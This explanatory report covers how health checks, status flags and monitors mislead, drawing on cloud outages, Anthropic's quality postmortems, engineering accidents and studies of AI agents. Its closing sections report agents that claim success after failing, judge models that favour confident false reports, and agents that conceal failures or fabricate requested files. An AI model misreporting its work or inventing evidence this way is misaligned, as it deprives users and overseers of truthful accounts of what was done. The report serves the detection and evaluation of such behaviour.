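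A stricter liveness probe can make things worse, because failing it causes a restart. If the probe also queried a database and the database went down, Kubernetes would restart every copy of a working program without repairing the database. Kubernetes' developers warn that badly designed liveness probes can cause cascading failures, in which restarts under heavy load leave the remaining copies with more work. They suggest using the liveness probe for the program itself and the readiness probe for the services it depends on. Removing a container from traffic is less disruptive than restarting it, but can still do damage if the check is wrong, as in the AWS outage of October 2025.

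### When users notice a failure and the monitor doesn't

Huang and colleagues based their 2017 account of gray failure on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In their model, a system contains an *observer*, which collects data on its health, and a *reactor*, which tries to repair it. The applications that use the system also measure how well it works for them. A gray failure occurs when the system registers as unhealthy in at least one application's measurements while it registers as healthy in the observer's. Huang and colleagues call this difference *differential observability*.

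| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Application finds it healthy** | No fault, or a minor hidden one | Early warning or false alarm |
| **Application finds it unhealthy** | Gray failure | Detected failure |

A fault often starts as a minor hidden one, becomes a gray failure, and goes unnoticed until it brings the system down. Memory leaks typically follow this course.

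In one group of Azure incidents, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections, for example because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats travelled through the host computer by an internal route that didn't use the faulty connection, so Azure's manager recorded the machines as healthy. No repair began until a customer reported a problem. In one case, a machine's network traffic fell soon after Azure moved it to another host. The manager recorded it as down only when the user rebooted it, and detected the underlying fault much later, though Huang and colleagues don't say exactly when.

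In another incident, a storage server was severely short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid the shortage from the manager, which kept sending the server data. The server crashed, rebooted, appeared healthy, received more data and crashed again. After repeated reboots, a detector eventually classified the server as beyond repair and removed it. Its removal increased the load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way, and the failures spread widely. The service that runs customers' machines had recorded a rise in disk errors before the storage service detected a problem.

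A third case involved network switches. When a switch stops completely, traffic takes another route, but a switch that silently drops some of its traffic stays in use. Suppose a request has to reach *m* servers, and the path to each one goes through one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular faulty switch at least once is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

With 16 switches and 100 servers, the chance that a request crosses any given switch is 99.8%, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches gives more protection against complete failures, but it also adds equipment that can fail partially.

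Gray failures can also mislead the people making repairs. When a storage or network fault cut a virtual machine off from its disk, the machine crashed, and a monitor could report this as a fault in the computing equipment. Teams blamed one another because none had clear evidence of the cause.

Averages can hide a gray failure even when the monitor measures the right thing. AWS's *Gray failures* gives the example of a system that raises an alarm if its average response time exceeds 60 milliseconds. Its three applications average 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. When the first slows by 40%, to 70, the overall average rises only to 59.7, so the alarm doesn't go off.

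Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of a system's health, just as a doctor checks temperature and blood pressure as well as a pulse. A cloud provider can't measure everything its customers' applications experience, but it can approximate this by sending test traffic between servers. It has to limit this traffic, because too much can burden a system that already has problems. They also recommend combining reports from many machines, using software outside the monitored system. For example, Azure engineers located overloaded storage and unplanned switch reboots by mapping disk failures onto the layout of the network.

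In *Paper review. Gray Failure*, on the blog muratbuffalo, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas argues for a simpler explanation, that gray failures come from an incomplete specification of "healthy". If operators had defined every behaviour they wanted, they would have noticed which ones their detectors didn't test and added detectors for those. For example, if a virtual machine needs its disk, its specification should list that requirement and include a check for it.

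This is a good explanation for the virtual machines with no network. Anyone who had written down "the customer can reach the network" could have noticed that the heartbeat didn't test it. It explains the faulty switch less well. Everyone already agrees that a switch should deliver its traffic, but when it silently drops a little of that traffic, finding the fault can require measurements from many places. A provider also can't write one definition of healthy for all its customers, because a 70-millisecond response may be fine for one and a failure for another.

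A specification also helps little if nobody checks the live system against it. In most of the silent failures that Lou, Jing and Huang analysed, developers already had a test for the behaviour that failed. Operators need a definition of healthy, as Demirbas says, and an observer that can check it. Demirbas also advises never hiding a fault silently, which can help with both. If software recovers from a lost message by sending it again, a record of each retry could expose a faulty network switch.

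### A service that stayed up while its answers got worse

The quality of an AI model's answers is hard to specify and varies from one request to the next. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models kept answering requests while three bugs made some of the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
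|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | Degraded answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words failed | 25–26 August | The likeliest word sometimes disappeared | 4–12 September |

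The routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as before, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

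The word-selection bug was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the routing bug began. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice of 9 September, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to identify the bugs. The bugs went undetected for less time in some models. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice about bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

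Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and they were also too noisy to reveal a small drop in quality. If a model typically gets 80% of 500 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those produced wrong answers, the expected score would fall by only 0.64 points.

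Anthropic also hadn't been running its quality evaluations continuously on the live service. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different equipment. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters and committed to evaluating the live service continuously.

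A similar problem occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the coding agent worse between 4 March and 20 April, while the underlying API was unaffected. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. In internal tests, the change had worked as intended, making waits much shorter and quality slightly lower, but many customers preferred the higher quality. This fits Demirbas's argument because the company and its customers disagreed about what counted as healthy.

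On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug also cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

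Customers again noticed the decline before the tests detected it. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The reasoning bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Reuse is much easier to measure than quality, so an alarm on its rate might have led engineers to the bug sooner, although it couldn't have shown that the answers were worse.

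### What an HTTP 200 shows about an agent

A web server sends the code HTTP 200 to report that it handled a request successfully. The code normally reflects whether the software ran without an error, not whether the content is true. When an AI service streams an answer as the model writes it, the server sends the code before the model finishes the answer.

If 99.9% of an agent's correct answers and 99.9% of its wrong answers arrive with an HTTP 200 status code, the code can't be used to tell whether an answer is correct. An error code is still useful for detecting that the service is down.

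Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue that standard health checks don't suit agents because they assume that an outsider can classify a program as simply healthy or unhealthy. They list five ways in which agents fail: 

- The agent's plan fails but the service still returns a 200.
- The agent loses information or acts on something out of date.
- Several agents coordinate badly.
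- An error spreads silently through later steps.
- The agent conceals its failure.

A failure can also appear many steps after its cause. In one of their examples, an outdated record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. Every step in between could return a 200, so an operator who counted successful responses would find nothing wrong until step 18.

### Making the signal depend on the work

A heartbeat is more informative if the part of the system that does the work sends it, and only after completing a unit of work and checking the result. A program that processes benefit claims could save a decision, read it back and test it against an invariant before sending a heartbeat. The message could include the number of claims completed and the time of the last one. If the program froze, couldn't save a decision or made one that broke the invariant, the heartbeats would stop.

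When a system has several parts, a small supervising program can combine their signals:

1. Each part records the time when it last completed and checked a unit of work.
2. The supervisor compares that time with a limit set for that part.
3. The supervisor resets the watchdog only if every part is within its limit.

A part with nothing to do would soon exceed its limit. The operator can prevent this by sending synthetic transactions during quiet periods, so there is always work to complete. The limit also has to allow for the longest normal unit of work. Breaking an hour-long job into five-minute pieces that the program can check separately allows a much shorter limit.

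The signal should travel by the same route as users' requests, unlike the Azure heartbeats. Operators should also look at results for each customer or group of customers, because an average can hide a serious problem for one of them. They should check that every required probe exists, since Kubernetes treats a missing probe as a success. Before putting the system into service, they can deliberately freeze the working part and see whether the heartbeat stops.

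The automatic response should depend on which check failed. A restart can fix a frozen program, but it rarely fixes one that calculates the wrong answer, and it may erase the evidence of what went wrong. When a program is producing wrong answers, it is usually better to stop the affected work and alert someone.

Something other than the agent should check the agent's work. If an agent books meetings, a separate program can look for each meeting in the calendar and send the heartbeat only if it finds the right time and guests.

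The heartbeat in the earlier calculation read OK in 80% of faulty hours, so an OK left a 4.0% chance of a fault. If sending it only after work passes a check reduced the 80% to 30%, an OK would leave about a 1.6% chance of a fault. The heartbeat would still continue during any failure the check didn't cover.

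## Judging status flags: what the flag was actually wired to

A status flag is more specific than a heartbeat because it names a condition, such as "valve closed" or "payment sent". The flag depends only on its input, which may be a command, an old number in memory or a circuit that also responds to something else. People still tend to read the label as a fact about the valve or the payment.

Judging a flag requires tracing it from the display back to what turns it on. Suppose two buildings have a panel light marked "door locked". In one, the light comes on when the controller sends current to the lock's motor. In the other, it comes on when the bolt presses a small switch inside the door frame. The panels look identical, but if the bolt jams halfway, only the second light stays off.

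Four questions catch most of the defects:

1. Does it show the command or the result?
2. Can it keep an old value?
3. Can it represent a bad reading?
4. What does it show when the sensor fails?

### Does it show the command or the result?

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as it should. When the pressure fell, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but the valve stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. From then on, the light would have looked the same whether the valve was open or shut.

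The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, through the valve and another outlet. The leak ended when operators closed a second valve on the same line.

Other instruments had pointed to a leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling reactor pressure. Anyone who put these readings together could have worked out that the valve was open, but no display combined them, and the light suggested the valve was closed.

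Some investigators blamed operator error, because the accident would have been minor if the staff had kept the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed about the cooling but thought that blaming the operators missed the fundamental causes, including what had confused them.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recounts that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and that the plant added the light in response. The light showed the state of the control system, but the operators needed to know whether the valve was open.

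A switch that the valve itself moves would be better evidence. A flow or temperature sensor in the pipe beyond the valve would be better still, because a damaged valve can reach its closed position and still leak. The command signal is still useful for comparison. An alarm can sound if the switch still reads "open" ten seconds after the control system sends "close".

### Can it keep an old value?

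NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over. A signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines.

The sensors were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains how the software handled it. The program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and ran logic equivalent to this:

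```
previous = current
current  = sensor reading
touchdown = false            (missing from Mars Polar Lander)
if previous and current are both true:
    touchdown = true
if touchdown and sensor is healthy and altitude gate is open:
    stop the engines
```

Without the third line, nothing reset the touchdown flag to false. The program was supposed to ignore the sensors until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, but it only delayed acting on the flag until then.

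| Moment | Sensor reads | Stored flag | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold | Touchdown, for a few milliseconds | Changes to true | Not yet started |
| Next minute or so | No touchdown | Still true | Start for the final descent |
| 40 metres | No touchdown | Still true | Stop |

The designers had included a health check at 40 metres that rejected any sensor still signalling touchdown. The sensors passed because by then they were correctly reading "no touchdown". But the decision to stop the engines used a stored earlier reading, which the check did not test.

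With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4, according to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000). A false signal from the unfolding legs probably shut the engines off, but nobody can confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent. The evidence comes from tests. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more always spans two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. When engineers unfolded a similar lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber, the signals lasted between 7 and 27 milliseconds, and each time the signal from at least one leg would have stopped the engines.

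The flag would have been wrong for about a minute before the engines stopped. Controllers on Earth learned that something had gone wrong only when the lander sent no signal after its scheduled landing. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described the software flaw in a presentation dated 28 January 2000, eight weeks later.

The error came from a reasonable precaution. Earlier missions had had trouble when a processor's workload jumped, so the designers started reading the sensors long before they needed the data. The system requirements said not to use those readings until the spacecraft was near the ground, but nobody copied that instruction into the software requirements, so nobody tested it. The aerospace journalist Graham Warwick reports that tests also missed the false signals because the touchdown sensors were miswired.

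Engineers added the missing line to the software for the next lander, planned for 2001. Another protection is to store the time of each reading with its value. A flag that reads "touchdown, 63 seconds ago" on a lander that is still descending is out of date, and a program can reject it with one comparison.

### Can it represent a bad reading?

Argo is an international programme that aims to keep about 3,000 robotic floats drifting in the oceans. Every ten days, each float measures temperature and salinity from the surface down to about 2,000 metres. It works out the depth from the water pressure, measured in decibars (one decibar is roughly a metre of water).

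Pressure sensors drift with age, but a float can measure its own error at the surface, where the sensor should read about zero. If it reads 4 decibars there, scientists can subtract 4 from the other readings. *Pressure Sensor Drifts in Argo and Their Impacts* (Barker, Dunn and colleagues, 2011) explains that older controller boards on the APEX, the most common type of float, changed every negative surface reading to zero. A float whose sensor read 3 decibars too low therefore transmitted the same surface value as one with a perfect sensor, so scientists could not use that value to correct the error.

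Barker and colleagues looked for APEX floats with these boards whose surface readings were zero at least 80% of the time. Waves make real surface readings noisy, so a long run of exact zeros is suspicious. They found 612 such floats and another 406 whose records were too short to tell whether they had the same problem. They estimated the hidden error by comparing the floats' measurements with good ones taken nearby within three months. The typical error was about −3 decibars.

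An error of three metres in depth matters because the warming being measured is so small. In the tropics and subtropics, a 5-decibar error in every float would shift the measured temperature of the upper ocean by more than 50 years of warming did. A pressure sensor that reads too low makes water seem shallower than it is. Deeper water is usually colder, so the ocean appears too cold at each depth.

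Truncation also makes partial corrections risky. If one float reads 3 decibars too high and another 3 too low, their average error is zero. If scientists correct the first from its surface reading but see only a zero from the second, the average error becomes −1.5 decibars. In the real data, too, errors from uncorrectable floats seemed largely to cancel those from correctable floats in the global average. The cancellation was much less reliable for individual regions.

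The boards could hide a sensor's drift for as long as the float worked, typically three to five years. Researchers began to suspect unusually low pressures when they compared Argo data with other measurements, and a newer board, the APF9, showed the negative drift directly because it transmitted the readings unchanged. A notice from Argo also mentions a firmware update for some of the older boards. Neither the new board nor the update could recover readings that an older board had already discarded. According to slides from a Euro-Argo meeting, there was still no agreed way to handle the affected measurements in 2009. Barker and colleagues recommended excluding all of them, about 17% of the Argo profiles collected by then, from studies of ocean warming.

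The software should keep an impossible value, such as a negative pressure, and mark it as suspect, because it is often the best evidence that a sensor has failed. Whoever wrote the truncation may have assumed that a negative pressure was impossible and therefore noise. The software also needs a separate value for "unknown", because otherwise it has to record a missing reading as either zero or the last reading.

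### What does it show when the sensor fails?

Railway engineers have asked this question for a long time. The Washington Metro divided its lines into sections and detected trains with an electrical circuit in each one:

1. A transmitter at one end sends a signal into the rails.
2. If the section is empty, a receiver at the other end picks up the signal and raises a relay, which means "vacant".
3. If a train is present, its wheels and axles divert the signal. The relay drops, which means "occupied".

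If the transmitter dies or a cable breaks, the signal disappears and the section reads "occupied". Trains stop unnecessarily, but they don't collide. This is a good design for any fault that removes the signal.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes a track circuit fault near Fort Totten station in June 2009. An amplifier in the transmitter gave off unwanted pulses, which travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, bypassing the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough that the receiver accepted them and kept the relay up while a train was standing in the section.

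The trouble began on 17 June, when a crew replaced a part beside the track and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. Both settings were within the specification. For the next five days, the circuit detected almost no trains.

The system sends a speed only to trains it can detect, and a train that receives none brakes automatically. Most trains got through the faulty section safely by luck, because they had enough momentum to coast into the next one, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, a train entered at about 25 mph in heavy traffic and stopped entirely within the faulty section. The system no longer detected it and sent the train behind it a speed of 55 mph. The second driver applied the emergency brake, but the stopped train had come into view too late to prevent a collision that killed nine people.

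The crew had noticed the circuit flickering between "vacant" and "occupied" and reported it, but nobody acted on the work order that the maintenance centre opened. The control centre's software also raised an alarm when a section's readings didn't fit the movement of a train. But it raised about 8,000 such alarms a week across the network, or one every 76 seconds, and deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

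The routine test was also too easy to pass. Technicians laid a wire across the rails to imitate an axle, but only near the transmitter. When investigators repeated the test after the crash, the circuit detected the wire near the transmitter, missed it in the middle of the section and detected it only intermittently at the far end. The crew leader recalled testing all three places on 17 June with good results, but the circuit's records were too erratic to confirm this or rule it out.

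The Metro had a similar failure in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains. The drivers behind them braked by hand and stopped an estimated 50 and 20 feet short. Records later showed that the circuit had been failing intermittently since at least October 1988 without anyone noticing. Engineers replaced the circuit's parts without finding the cause and told technicians to test the middle of each section. None of the technicians interviewed after Fort Totten knew about that instruction.

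The engineers had also written a program to search the records for sections that read "vacant" too soon after a train entered the next section. Even a short train needs at least three seconds to leave the first section, so if it reads "vacant" sooner than that, its circuit has probably failed to detect the train. The engineers recommended running the program once a month, but the Metro had no documents to show that anyone did. Even if someone had, a monthly check could easily have missed a fault that lasted five days.

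After the crash, the Metro began running the program twice a day and started work on immediate alerts. Technicians tested 1,482 circuits by the end of 2009 and found 82 in which the pulses reached the receiver. In eight of those, the pulses were strong enough that the circuit needed adjustment. The NTSB recommended removing that generation of equipment.

An operator who asks what a flag shows when its sensor fails should consider at least three kinds of failure: the signal disappears, it freezes at a normal value, or another source produces a similar signal. Designers often plan only for the signal disappearing.

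### The same defects in ordinary software

A program can record a command as a result just as the valve's light did. Consider these two lines from a program that pays benefit claims:

```
send_payment(claim)
claim.status = "success"
```

If `send_payment` returns an error code and the program ignores it, the second line still sets the *success field*, which then shows only that the program reached that line. A safer program first sets the status to "unknown", then looks up the payment in the bank's records and changes the status to "success" only if the payment is there. If the program crashes halfway, the status stays "unknown". When an AI agent writes the field, it can also misjudge whether it did the work.

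An *exit code* is a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success, but the programmer decides when to return it. A program that catches an error, logs it and then ends normally will usually return zero. A typical Unix script, which runs several commands in order, returns the exit code of its last command. If a backup script fails to copy anything but then successfully prints "finished" as its last command, it returns zero.

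Chained programs can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose a backup job uses one program to export a database and a second to compress the data. If the export fails immediately, the second program compresses nothing, creates a small but valid file and reports success. By default, the common Unix shell Bash takes the chain's exit code from the last program. A setting called `pipefail` makes the chain report failure if any program in it fails. Even with that setting, somebody has to restore a backup occasionally to find out whether it contains the data.

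*Empty results* resemble Argo's zeros. A nightly search for duplicate payments may find none because there are none, because it looked in an old table, or because its password had expired and the program turned the error into an empty list. All three can appear on a dashboard as "0 problems". Recording how many payments the search examined helps distinguish them, since "0 of 48,210" is more reassuring than "0 of 0". The operator can also plant a fake duplicate and set an alarm to go off if the search misses it.

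### A short test for any flag

Operators should run these tests on a spare system or during maintenance, so that a wrong reading can't hurt anyone. The tests are meant to find accidental defects, and someone who falsifies readings may be able to pass them all.

1. Trace the flag from the display back to the physical condition or record it describes. At each step, write down what makes the value change.
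2. Send the command but block the result, for example by disconnecting the valve's motor. The flag should not change to "closed".
3. Trigger the flag briefly, then undo the condition. The flag should change back, and its timestamp should be current.
4. Feed in values that are too high, too low and impossible, and then no value at all. None of them should look like a normal reading.
5. Disconnect the sensor, freeze it at a normal value, and inject a false signal. Write down what the flag shows each time and what the automation would do next.
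6. Create the real condition everywhere it could occur, including the middle of the track.
7. Search the flag's history for things that can't happen, such as trains that vanish or months of identical zeros.

Engineers should repeat the tests after any change to the wiring, software or settings, including a change that corrects the test itself. On Mars Polar Lander, engineers fixed the sensor wiring but did not repeat the full leg test, according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001). A second test with the sensors connected properly could have shown before launch that the software stored the false touchdown signal.

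## Judging an AI agent's report of its own work

When an ordinary program reports "success", an engineer can trace the message to the line of code that produced it. With an AI agent, the model that did the work also writes the report, usually as a closing message to the user. If the model overlooked an error, it will probably leave that error out of the report too.

*False success* is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the records show that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. An agent that had issued the refund would have sent the same message. A refusal or an error would prompt the customer to try again, but this customer has no reason to do so until the money fails to arrive.

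### How often agents report success after failing

Advani counted false successes in two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A program grades each run by comparing the final database with the correct one, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Eight families of models made 9,876 runs and failed 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

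Across the airline and retail tasks, the agents failed 22% of runs, and 45% to 48% of those failures ended with a false claim of success. A claim of success is still some evidence, though weak, that the work is done. If every successful run ended with one, seeing a claim would lower the chance of failure from 22% to about 12%, or to 16% if ambiguous messages count as claims.

In the phone company's tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer shares control and can check the system's state, so a false claim is presumably less likely to go unnoticed. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one group of tasks works this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

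The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for things like email, payments and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status was uninformative. Advani excluded those designs, along with runs that ended without a status. In 75.8% of the 1,879 remaining failures, the agent had written "success". The share was higher for failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

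Models that reason at length before answering did not reliably do better. On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to give reasons why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Why AI judges miss false success

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model, called a *judge*, read the transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored judges by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the judge tends to rate real successes as more suspicious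 than false ones.

For example, suppose a detector scores two false successes at 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes at 0.5 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four pairings of a false success with a real one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving that judge the full task specification, including requirements the agent never saw, produced 0.63, so lack of information was not the main problem.

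The judges relied too much on confident wording. Three of them scored runs containing phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC was only 0.18 to 0.30. They usually rated the honest agent as more suspicious, so an operator who ranked agents by these scores would favour those that hide their failures.

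Simple text classifiers did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which combinations tend to accompany false success. Unlike the judges, they were trained on many runs with known outcomes. They may partly be detecting the kinds of request that agents often get wrong.

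In 1,000 runs like these, leaving out admitted and ambiguous failures, about 70 would be false successes. If the classifier flagged 100 runs for a person to review, about 50 of them would be false successes, and the other 20 false successes would be among the 900 unflagged runs. The chance of a false success would therefore be about 50% in a flagged run and 2% in an unflagged one.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of false successes, even if every flag is right. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so it gives a fairer comparison. By a rough calculation, if only 7% of the judge's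 runs were false successes, about 11% of its flags would be right, which is still far worse than the classifier's 50%.

The classifiers also have weaknesses. When trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, they reached only about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, they reached between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote honest failure messages in a confident style, both classifiers and judges changed their verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A model update that changes an agent's tone could also change their verdicts.

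A classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but that test contained no successful runs. The classifier separated failed runs that agents reported as successes from those they reported as failures, which an operator can already do by reading the status. The judges in both tests were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones might do better.

### Checking the records instead of the transcript

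In August 2026, Microsoft released ThinkingBox, a system that grades agents by the records they leave behind. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the guest only finds out at check-in.

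ThinkingBox starts every run with a separate copy of the same records, which other runs can't change. A simulated guest provides the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. Afterwards, a program checks that the request is on the booking and that the support ticket is closed with the right code. The agent can take any route to that result. A judge model decides only whether the message told the guest that the room was subject to availability, which it can reasonably do because the answer is in the text.

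Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, then worked out how many of the 79,853 failed runs would have passed weaker checks that look only at the transcript and the tool log:

| What the monitor requires | Failed runs that pass |
|---|---|
| The agent says it is done and asks no further question | 84.86% |
| It also called at least one tool that changes records | 80.88% |
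| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

Not all of these are false successes, because an agent can pass all three checks and still report a problem in its closing message. But the checks are weak. The models failed about 66% of all runs, and even if every successful run passed all three checks, 56% of the runs that passed would still be failures.

In one failed run, an employee asked for write access to a company system. The tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent should have removed the old access and granted the new one, but instead it replied that it had updated the access. In another run, a customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill. Every tool call worked, and the agent truthfully said it had granted an extension. But this was the customer's third extension in 12 months and the limit was two, so only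 a check against the expected records could reveal the failure.

About 43% of the failed runs left a record or change that should not have been there. A check for only the requested change would miss those. Even a full comparison of records misses some problems. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grade does not depend on the closing message, so an agent that makes the right changes but misdescribes them still passes. An agent that breaks procedure but makes the right changes can also pass. The comparison also requires someone to know the right final state, which is much easier in a test than in live work.

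### Why some tasks fail every time

GPT-5.4, the best model in Microsoft's August comparison, succeeded in 65.36% of single runs, a measure called *pass@1*. It completed 91.12% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (*pass@20*) and 25.25% of them every time (*pass^20*). If it had the same independent chance of success in every run of every task, the share of tasks it completed 20 times in a row would be only about 0.02%:

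$$0.6536^{20}\approx 0.0002$$

The model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It completed 128 of the 507 tasks every time and never completed 45. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would probably not have completed any task every time, and it would almost certainly have completed every task at least once.

Li and colleagues also tested newer models, and the pattern was stronger:

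| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower success rate than GPT-5.4 but is much more predictable. Predictability helps an operator who can run each kind of task several times before launch, because those runs will reveal most of the tasks the agent can't do. It also limits the value of retries, because an agent that always fails a task may still report success in all ten of ten runs.

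### Agents that invent the missing file

Some agents produce false evidence to support a false claim. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had made impossible to complete as requested, for example by disabling the file-reading tool. They called the behaviour *upward deception*, after subordinates who hide failures from a superior. An AI judge graded the answers. Because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, the judge only had to answer simple questions, such as whether the agent had mentioned the problem.

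| Problem | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the information | Answered anyway | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | Left out the failed download | 72.1% |
| | Invented the file | 22.3% |
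| The document did not exist online | Left out the failed download | 60.7% |
| | Invented the file | 45.0% |

In the worst cases, the agent wrote the document itself, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were a download. That file would pass an outcome check that only tested whether the file existed. A better check would compare the file with the publisher's copy, or look for the download in a network log that the agent can't edit.

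Some ordinary instructions made concealment more common. Three models failed to report the problem in 88% to 95% of runs when they had to answer in a fixed format, and in 48% to 73% when they didn't. An agent that may only answer A, B, C or D isn't allowed to say that the file didn't open. Telling the agents to report problems and not to guess lowered the rate of undisclosed failures from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

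Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested a dedicated tool for reporting failure. It reduced the rate of undisclosed failures from 92.5% to 25% when the file-reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. A way to report failure is therefore worth adding, but an operator can't rely on the agent to use it.

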